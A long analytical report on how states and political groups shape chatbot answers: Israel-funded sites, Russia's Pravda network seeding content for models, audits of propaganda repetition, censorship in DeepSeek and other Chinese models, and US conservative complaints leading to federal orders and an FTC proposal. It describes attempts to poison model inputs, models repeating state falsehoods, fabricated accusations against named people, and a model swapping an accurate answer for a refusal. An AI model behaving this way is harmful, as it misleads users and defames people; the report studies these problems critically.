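In his defence, Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the filings were public and that the paper hadn't uncovered anything. Every site has a footer notice that the material is "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". He also said that the sites corrected false claims by Iran and that it was ethical to make sure AI systems had accurate information.

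Critics reply that chatbot users rarely see the notice. According to Responsible Statecraft, they would have to ask for the sources, open the page and scroll to the bottom. Drop Site News reports that when it asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the link to Israel, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

Chatbots can therefore pass on the notice, but the test probably made this easier than usual. It named Paxpoint, which gave the chatbot a reason to describe the site and its publisher, whereas someone who asks about Hezbollah hasn't asked about the site. A search tool often gives the model only the passages that best match the question, and a legal notice in the footer matches almost no question. The answer can then lack the notice even though no one decided to remove it.

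AI companies could fix this fairly easily for disclosed material. The notice uses standard wording, so a search tool could detect it and attach the sponsor's name to every passage from the page. The label might not make users much more sceptical, since a plain label had little effect in the British persuasion experiment. But "Paid for by the State of Israel" is more specific than a general warning about bias.

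Parscale's claim to be correcting falsehoods is harder to assess. Some of the articles may well do so, but accuracy isn't how his success is measured under the contract. According to the Examiner, Clock Tower X is evaluated partly on "sentiment movement", meaning how far people's feelings shift. That gives the firm a reason to publish facts that help its client and leave out those that don't. A site that does this could make a chatbot's answers less even-handed even if everything on it is correct.

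### What disclosure did and did not change

Journalists exposed this effort with the help of a disclosure law. They read the contract, followed the amendments and visited the sites, and did not have to detect anything in a chatbot's answers. Visigent's offer did not become public through such a law.

Political opponents also helped expose the contract. Nick Cleveland-Stout reported on it for both Drop Site and Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine. The institute favours a more restrained US foreign policy and has criticised Israel's influence in Washington. This is some evidence that rivals expose each other's efforts, but they did not show, with a repeatable test, that the chatbots had become slanted.

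Exposure also doesn't seem to have deterred Clock Tower X or its client, and it did them little harm. The firm knew from the start that its contract would be public. News of it appeared within weeks, and the monthly payments later rose from $1.5 million to $4.5 million. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 16 filings of campaign material from the firm in July 2026, including two on 30 July, after Drop Site's article came out. Another filing followed on 2 August.

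FARA also has gaps. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, reports that in 2025 the government gave enforcement less priority and disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force. The Quincy Institute found that influencers paid by Israel had not disclosed the payments. American groups acting on their own behalf don't have to register, so a domestic organisation could build the same network without a notice in the footer. The law requires registered firms to report their contracts and materials, but not how often chatbots cite those materials.

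Anthropic told the Examiner that Claude's results can vary because it relies on another company's search infrastructure. Anthropic also said it reviews cases where users see low-quality sources and tries to make them rarer. Google declined to comment, and OpenAI did not reply.

No published test since July 2026 shows whether chatbots still cite the Clock Tower sites. The last payment in the June schedule was for October, but the pages can still appear in searches as long as they stay online. An AI company could block all 11 addresses in its search tool in an afternoon, but removing what a model had already learned from them would be much harder.

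## Russian and Chinese state narratives in chatbots

A state can get its views into chatbots' answers by publishing text aimed at other countries' models, as Israel did through its contractor. Russia's Pravda network is the best-known attempt at this. A state can also do it by setting rules for the models that companies build at home, and China is the main example.

### Who the Pravda sites are for

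Pravda, Russian for "truth", is a network of about 150 websites that present themselves as news sites. They copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025).

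Few people seem to read these articles. The technology site The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The German site has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, traced 80% of the German site's sources to Telegram channels and concluded that the articles were meant mainly for chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had reached a similar conclusion in February 2025.

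This is an inference, because a site with few readers may have failed to attract them. Its owners may also want to rank in search engines, or to get around European sanctions on Russian state media. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites as sources. These citations give banned outlets another way to reach readers. Kremlin campaigns also often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets, so the millions of articles might be meant to impress funders.

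The network's early history also suggests that it had another purpose at first. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea, had worked in search engine optimisation. The network launched 41 domains between April and December 2022, according to Centrum.cz, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. The operators could still have turned to AI later.

NewsGuard supports its view with a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Researchers suspect that Dougan is involved in the Pravda network's efforts to influence AI, but in this remark he described what he thought possible and didn't mention the network.

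The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions. One project would have created about 200,000 German web pages and edited at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Another, proposed less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election, was an Armenian imitation of Wikipedia. Bloomberg found three such sites, and their hosting provider later blocked them.

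The documents show that people working for the Kremlin have planned to seed chatbots. It is reasonable to guess that Pravda has the same aim, but NewsGuard overstates the evidence when it calls this "confirmed".

### One false claim in three, or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story with an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a malign prompt meant to get the chatbot to produce the falsehood. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest.

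Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, at universities in Britain and Switzerland, ran a smaller test on 22 April 2025 and got a much lower rate. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

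The types of prompt could account for much of this difference. All 13 were yes-or-no questions, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", and none told the chatbot to write propaganda. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and these produced 150 of the 450 answers. About 151 answers repeated a falsehood, so malign prompts could in principle account for nearly all of them. Some presumably came from the other prompts, but the overall rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

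A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that a prompt's wording can affect how often Russian state-attributed sources appear in chatbots' answers. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages. These sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to prompts that demanded support for a pro-Russian claim.

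The choice of subject has an even larger effect. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard, wrote three about well-known false claims, and based five on obscure details in Pravda articles. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists the Pravda citations for each question. There were none for the three well-known claims. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of 32 answers to four of the other questions, including one about American biological laboratories in Armenia, and in none of the 72 answers to the remaining nine. Asking only those four questions would have given Copilot a citation rate of 88%.

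Citing Pravda sites was also largely separate from supporting false claims. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave most of the Pravda citations but rarely supported the claims.

### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have neglected. They argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, including broad ones.

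The two explanations can be reconciled, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. No such pilot existed, so no reliable outlet had written about him, and several chatbots repeated the story, according to *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025).

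Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure claims. This is a good argument that Pravda does not carefully target voids. But a network that copies everything will still fill many of them, and its owners may be satisfied with that.

Their test also can't rule out an effect through training, because a model trained on Pravda's claims could repeat them without citing anything. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's government, so such an effect is possible. Solomon Messing, a co-author of Waight and colleagues' study of state media in training data, found that newer models complete phrases from such media more often than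 the models in that study did. Nobody has shown the same for Pravda's articles.

Chatbots may be most likely to cite Pravda in languages with little text online. Sadeghi reports tests in which they were particularly likely to do so in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. ISD found little difference between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, all of which have plenty of independent news.

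Like the weakness that helps the sites Israel paid for, the one that helps Pravda isn't itself political. But if Pravda's operators know about it, they are exploiting it.

### The audits of 2026

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). This rate is much higher than NewsGuard's 48% in 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2026 test used different stories and had no malign prompts.

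NPR also ran the questions through search engines, a comparison most audits omit. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, and cited state-aligned sites about as often. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda.

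The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation that poses as a human rights group and was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. One claim was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed such claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the source's status, and 52% rejected the claims in some way.

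*Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the Demos test shows only that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, and doesn't prove that Russia rigged the sites for AI. Some of the models tested were also small or old. OpenAI said that its model in the test had since been retired and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which asked only about subjects it had identified as data voids. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about a fifth of all its answers), and Mistral did so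 in 48% (about a third of all its answers).

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. GDI asked Mistral eight times, and its answer changed each time, sometimes saying that Russia had taken the village and sometimes that there was no evidence. Claude reported the Russian claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation. Under its rules, GDI still counts this as repeating the claim, though many readers would call it a good answer.

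| Audit | Questions | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda stories, a third of prompts malign | Repeats the false story | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, some on well-known claims | Supports the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on the war, from neutral to malicious | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
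| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 lurid claims from one fake rights group | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 17% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent stories, neutral and leading questions | Fails to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

These rates can't show whether chatbots have got better or worse, because no two audits used the same questions and measure. They show that the risk is concentrated in obscure subjects, but only the AI companies could say how often real users ask about those subjects.

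A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian. The models had no web access, so the benchmark measures trained slant rather than the effect of live search. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus was also near the top, while the models of the French company Mistral were in the bottom third. A model's home country was evidently a poor guide to how well it resisted Russian claims. Another Claude model scored the answers, which might have favored Anthropic's models, although disinformation experts had checked its scoring.

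### Models built under state control

In November 2023 Vladimir Putin complained that Western AI models were biased and sometimes ignored Russian culture, and he promised to invest more in Russian AI. A government that controls its country's AI companies can get the slant it wants without influencing foreign ones.

Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, is an extreme example. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported that Igor Samokhodsky, a Ukrainian analyst, asked six models about seven Russian narratives in three languages. Alice supported the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. Samokhodsky filmed it giving a correct answer about Russia's massacre in Bucha and then replacing the answer with a refusal. This suggests that a filter acts after the model writes its reply, so retraining the model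 might not remove the bias.

China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The best-known Chinese models are nonetheless popular abroad, partly because many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025.

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral in March 2025 to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other models did. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among the countries and regions tested. Mistral did not rate Macron, the president of its home country, higher than the other models did.

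DeepSeek therefore favoured China only in comparison with its rivals. Its ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese. GPT-4o rated Xi much lower overall but showed similar language effects, which suggests that at least part of the shift comes from the available text rather than from Chinese rules.

The rules may be visible in the reasoning that DeepSeek writes out before its answer. When Chang and colleagues asked it to rate Xi and explain its rating, this reasoning included "avoiding commentary on domestic policies", and the answer declared support for Xi's leadership. They see this as direct evidence of a built-in restriction. The reasoning shows that DeepSeek treats the subject as sensitive, but it can't show whether the company wrote an instruction or the model learned the habit from its training text.

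Chang and colleagues also tested whether favouring a leader makes a model agree with falsehoods. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view each leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. The more favourable the assigned view, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods. This shows that a model can act out an assigned opinion consistently, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's own preference for Xi leads it to mislead people.

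In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US national standards institute, tested for falsehoods more directly. It compared three versions of DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. NIST (2025) reports that, on 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS reports the same pattern in English and Chinese.

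The ratio alone doesn't show how common such answers are, since four times as many could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. It also applies only to politically sensitive questions about China. In Samokhodsky's audit, all of DeepSeek's answers about Ukraine in English and Ukrainian were at least partly correct. In Russian, two of its seven answers (29%) supported the Kremlin's version.

CAISI ran the models on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to companies that download DeepSeek, while people who use DeepSeek's own service may face additional filters.

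Censorship in other Chinese models can vary by language. A later evaluation by NIST's CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A developer with customers abroad has a commercial reason to satisfy government censors only in the language they care about most. Testing such a model only in English would miss most of its slant.

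### Who gains from the findings

Most of the organisations that exposed these slants had something to gain. NewsGuard sells FAILSafe, a service that supplies AI companies with debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites. Findings that chatbots often repeat false claims are good advertising for it. In NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, an executive says the company's data "completely eliminated" false claims from a model's answers in an experiment. GDI has a similar interest, since it compiles lists of risky sites and recommends exclusion lists as a partial solution.

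The US government has its own reasons to criticise DeepSeek. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tests of whether Chinese models follow state narratives. The resulting report described them as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. The Trump administration was also setting rules on ideological bias in American models. The report benefited American companies as well. It found GPT-5 mini 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

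These interests may affect which results get published and when, though they don't make the findings false. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The same control over publication would let a government release only the results that embarrass a rival.

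It therefore matters whether outsiders can repeat the tests. NewsGuard's rate of 34% is hard to check because it didn't publish its full set of prompts, as Alyukov and colleagues complain, or its results for each chatbot. It withheld those results on the grounds that the problem was systemic, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Alyukov and colleagues put all their materials online, and ISD printed its question list.

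Nobody can exactly repeat an old test of ChatGPT or Copilot, even with the original questions, but DeepSeek's published models stay the same. A sceptic can download the version CAISI tested and ask it about Taiwan years later. This makes the Chinese slant easier to verify than Pravda's effect. An academic study by Chang and colleagues also found a milder version of the slant six months before CAISI published its findings.

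### What changed after the Pravda audits

Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda by May 2025, two months after NewsGuard's report. But according to Sadeghi, they still repeated Russian falsehoods and cited other propaganda sites instead. ISD counted only two Pravda links across 300 answers in October 2025, and in 2026 NDR found that chatbots cited the network in response to two of 30 queries.

The links hadn't disappeared, though. A web-traffic analysis reported by 24 Kanal found that Claude accounted for almost 10% of News Pravda's referrals in the last quarter of 2025. That may be a small number of visits, since few people read these sites.

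It isn't clear whether AI companies deliberately blocked the network or improved their search tools in general. Some developers do filter its articles out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European-language model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and applied stricter filters to Russian-language text.

GDI tested whether blocking Russian sites changed Claude's answers. When Claude searched normally, listed Russian sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers. When 191 sites were blocked, they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the Russian claim hardly differed, at 10 with normal search and 13 with the block. GDI considers the sample too small to show an effect either way. Blocking may have made little difference because other sites repeat the same claims, and a block doesn't add reliable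 reporting to replace them.

Blocking could make any remaining slant harder to detect. A user who sees a Pravda link beside a claim can look up the source. If the chatbot takes the same claim from an unfamiliar blog, or gives no source, the user loses that warning. An audit that counted only links would record a correction even if the chatbot still repeated the claim.

Exposure also led to some narrow fixes. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. These changes may help people who ask the same questions, but finding out whether the companies fixed anything more general would require testing new questions about other obscure claims.

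### Retrained copies

Pressuring DeepSeek to correct its slant towards the Chinese government is unlikely to work, because the company has to obey that government. But outsiders can retrain its open-weight models. In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions that the original refused or answered with the official Chinese line. Perplexity reported that the copy kept almost all of R1's reasoning ability. The release was also political marketing, since the name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

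Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a later case in which researchers asked a DeepSeek model about the detention of Uyghurs in China. The model claimed there was no evidence that detention camps existed. A model distilled from it (trained on its outputs) answered, more accurately, that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

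One question can't show how much of the slant is gone. A convincing test would put several hundred questions to the original and the copy, in both Chinese and English, since censorship can differ between languages. It should also include subjects on which Chinese officials are right or their critics exaggerate. A copy trained only to contradict Beijing might get those wrong, which would mean its slant had been reversed. Paired requests about China and the United States would help detect this.

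A retrained copy, even a perfect one, doesn't replace the original model. DeepSeek's app doesn't switch to the retrained version, and nobody can recall the files developers have already downloaded. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report that September. Firms that already know about the problem are the most likely to choose a retrained copy.

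## The American conservative campaign against left-leaning chatbots

American conservatives complain that chatbots are biased against them, and have tried to change this by publishing examples, suing AI companies and writing federal policy. This is the clearest case of political actors exposing a slant that hurts them.

Others have found the slant too. In June 2026 the Washington Post reported that every leading chatbot it tested leaned left, including Elon Musk's Grok, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived such a lean. But the conservatives' own evidence varies widely in quality, even if they are right that chatbots lean left.

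### What the complainants tested

Many of the complaints come from the Media Research Center (MRC), a nonprofit that monitors news media and technology companies for what it regards as liberal bias and censorship. In 2025 it publicised a study in which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to rate 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria. Centre-left think tanks averaged 3.4 out of 5 on objectivity, compared with 1.8 for right-leaning ones, including AEI, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025).

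The study produced 1,560 ratings if every chatbot rated every think tank on every criterion. It also applied the same criteria to both sides, which makes it the most systematic of these complaints. However, think tanks differ in more than their politics, so the study can't separate political slant from differences in reputation or quality. A better test would show the chatbots the same research paper many times, changing only the think tank named on the cover.

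The MRC has also examined which news publishers AI companies pay. In August 2025 its president, David Bozell, wrote to the White House budget office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about 97 agreements between five AI companies and media firms. According to *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025), published on the MRC's own site NewsBusters, 59% of the outlets were left-leaning and 5% right-leaning.

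These percentages cover only the 39 outlets whose politics the ratings company AllSides had classified. They also don't quite match the MRC's description of its method, which lists 21 outlets on the left, 14 in the centre and two on the right. That makes 37 outlets, and 59% of 39 would be 23, not 21. A larger problem is that the MRC counted contracts and didn't test any chatbot's answers. Buying articles from left-leaning newspapers might give a chatbot a source slant, but showing this would require comparing its answers with and without those articles.

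Another complaint concerned Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine who had written crude posts on Reddit. According to Fox News, three chatbots largely left out its new report about the posts when asked, "What are the latest major developments involving Graham Platner?" ChatGPT did mention the posts, but mainly as material for Republican attacks. The omission could reflect a political slant, or the chatbots' search tools could have missed a recent article. Asking the same question about his Republican opponent, Susan Collins, in a week with bad news about her would help show which explanation is right.

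The same Fox News article repeats an MRC complaint that in January 2026 ChatGPT denied that the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. A gunman had killed him the previous September. Models often lack information about events after their training ends, so this mistake is evidence of a slant only if ChatGPT does better on equally recent events involving Democrats.

In September 2026 the MRC reported that AI models ranked Donald Trump among the greatest threats to democracy, slightly below Hitler. OpenAI replied that this "shouldn't happen" and that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default" (Pariseau, 2026, *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler*). In follow-up headlines, the MRC and Fox News described ChatGPT as changing its answer.

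The MRC then asked ChatGPT to find the Fox News article about the earlier answer. In one session on 9 September, ChatGPT didn't find it and denied having made the comparison. Moon (2026), in *ChatGPT Erases History, Hides Its Previous Response Comparing Trump to Hitler*, treats this as an attempt to hide the evidence. A more ordinary explanation is that a chatbot generally can't see its conversations with other people. ChatGPT told the researchers that it couldn't browse past conversations.

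On 12 September, Erica Knight, a publicist who has advised FBI director Kash Patel, posted a comparison closer to a matched test. She asked ChatGPT to improve a promotional post about Vice President JD Vance. It offered to write a neutral version but refused to strengthen a political endorsement. When she gave it a promotional post about California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, it produced a version calling him "a formidable presidential candidate in 2028". The Western Journal's *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance* presents this as evidence that ChatGPT is innately biased.

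Pairing the requests was a good idea, but one pair is very little evidence. Suppose ChatGPT refuses a random fifth of requests to polish an endorsement, regardless of party. It will refuse the Vance endorsement and polish the Newsom one in 16% of such pairs (0.2 × 0.8), and do the opposite in another 16%. If 1,000 people try it, about 160 will see what Knight saw. Conservatives among them have a reason to post the result, while people who see the reverse may not think it worth mentioning.

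The Western Journal's account also leaves it unclear whether the two posts had the same wording apart from the names. To make a convincing case, Knight would have needed identical posts about a few dozen politicians from each party, with many attempts at each, which would have taken an afternoon and some help from a programmer.

On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, the MRC published six chatbots' answers to whether people should have to show photo ID to vote. Only ChatGPT answered "No", according to Ruiz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say ‘No’ to Photo ID*. One question can't show a slant across issues, however often researchers ask it.

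Ruiz's article appeared that afternoon, while voters in at least six states were deciding on voter ID measures. OpenAI could hardly have changed the model before the polls closed. A correction might still have mattered for later elections, but the timing makes more sense if the aim was to get attention.

### False claims about Starbuck and Blackburn

One of two well-known complaints about invented facts came from Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. He sued Meta for defamation in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He had learned of the claim from a screenshot that a motorcycle dealer posted online. Meta settled in August, and Starbuck began advising the company on political bias in its AI.

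In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google that its Gemma model had made up a rape accusation against her when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers, and said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer product. Developers could still use Gemma elsewhere, and the removal did not show that Google had fixed the fault.

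Both had good reason to complain. But models generate false claims about people of every political persuasion, and neither complaint was based on a comparison with similar Democrats. Researchers could test Gemma for slant by asking it Blackburn's question about several hundred current and former senators and checking whether it produced more false accusations against Republicans.

Starbuck probably gained the most of any complainant, because the settlement gave him a say in how Meta deals with political bias. His case also shows that one person can use a lawsuit to gain the kind of influence over an AI company that otherwise requires a large organisation. The table compares the complaints.

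| Complaint | What it rested on | What would test for a slant | What the complainant gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEI's think tank ratings | Five chatbots, 26 think tanks, 12 criteria | The same paper under different think tanks' names | A finding that other conservatives publicised |
| MRC on media contracts | 97 contracts, 39 with a political rating | Answers with and without the licensed articles | An occasion to petition two federal agencies |
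| Fox News on Platner | One question to three chatbots | The same question about Collins | A story about rival news sources |
| Knight on Vance and Newsom | One pair of requests | Many politicians and many attempts | Press coverage |
| Ruiz on voter ID | One question to six chatbots | Other issues and wordings | A story on election day |
| Starbuck against Meta | False claims about one person | The same questions about similar Democrats | A settlement and an advisory role |
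| Blackburn against Google | A false accusation against one person | The same question about other senators | Restricted access to the model, and publicity |

None of them combined repeated prompts with closely matched subjects. They still got results, and Starbuck and Blackburn got more from their complaints than AEI did from its much larger study. A company has an obvious legal reason to act on a false accusation against a named person, but a statistical lean gives no particular person grounds to sue.

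### From complaints to federal orders

Conservatives also had allies in government who could pressure AI companies. In January 2025, the month he returned to office, Trump signed an order calling for AI systems free from ideological bias. Vance made the same demand at a summit in Paris in February, according to The Christian Post's *Vance warns AI being weaponized to 'rewrite history, surveil, censor speech'*.

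That July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to The New Republic, a liberal magazine, he objected that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested this might be consumer fraud. Such a ranking is partly a matter of opinion, so Bailey was proposing to apply a law against false advertising to something close to a political judgment.

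In the same month, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can partly comply by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. The ideas the order singles out, such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, all come from the left.

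The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. It told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts, collect documents from vendors about how their models work, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. The guidance set no passing score on a test of political bias, so an agency could buy a model with a considerable trained slant as long as the vendor had not added it on purpose and supplied the required documents.

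Executive Order 14365, also from December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order's main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Trump claimed in the order that the law forced companies to embed ideological bias in their models, but Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the law did not expressly require this. When Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law in spring 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May.

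The FTC's answer was due in March but came out on 1 July, by which time the law that had prompted it was no longer in its original form.

### How a slant could count as deception

The FTC enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which gives it no general power to regulate opinions. Its proposed statement therefore bases the agency's authority over chatbots on what their makers lead customers to expect.

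The FTC concludes that consumers reasonably expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy and do what they ask, within technical limits. As evidence, it quotes AI companies' marketing, which for years has presented their products as tools that give the best answer they can. A company that deliberately makes its model pursue some other aim is "steering" it. If the company doesn't tell users, it may be deceiving them, and it can break the law even if only a "significant minority" are misled, according to the National Law Review.

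Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that the FTC is concerned with design decisions that steer a model, not with ordinary mistakes. One example is training a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in a factual answer. Avoiding controversial topics and trying to limit legal risk also count as steering. A company that steers its model to comply with a state law can still be liable.

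Companies may pursue aims other than giving the best possible answer, but they must make this clear to users, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough. The more surprising the aim, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Such notices may protect users less than the FTC hopes, since a plain label had little effect in the British persuasion experiment.

The FTC's theory is a poor fit for the slant that conservatives complain about. Suppose two chatbots both recommend equal shares when asked how to divide an estate. One learned this from web pages, and its developer never thought about it. The other's developer considers equal shares fairer and rewarded the model for recommending them. Both chatbots influence families in the same way, but the proposal would cover only the second. If the left lean comes mostly from pretraining data, or is an unintended effect of post-training,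 the proposal wouldn't cover it.

The proposal could also discourage some attempts to make chatbots more neutral. If a company responds to complaints by training its chatbot to refuse political questions, then under the FTC's reasoning it might have to tell users prominently that it is deliberately avoiding controversial topics.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) remains a proposal. The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish it and that it would take comments until 31 July. The Federal Register lists no effective date, and there is no sign that the agency had adopted a final version by early December. A final version would explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law but would not itself create new duties.

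According to *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, the agency followed up in August with a related statement on disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. Free Press opposes both measures.

### Honesty about aims, or an official truth

Supporters of these measures argue, with some justification, that AI companies ignored a real slant until someone with power complained. Researchers at the University of East Anglia reported in 2023 that ChatGPT leaned left, and the Washington Post still found a lean three years later. But OpenAI answered the MRC's complaint about Trump and Hitler within about a day, when Trump administration officials and Republicans in Congress were already attacking the company.

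The argument would be stronger if government power had clearly worked, but the order on federal purchasing had evidently not removed the chatbots' lean when the Post tested them almost a year later.

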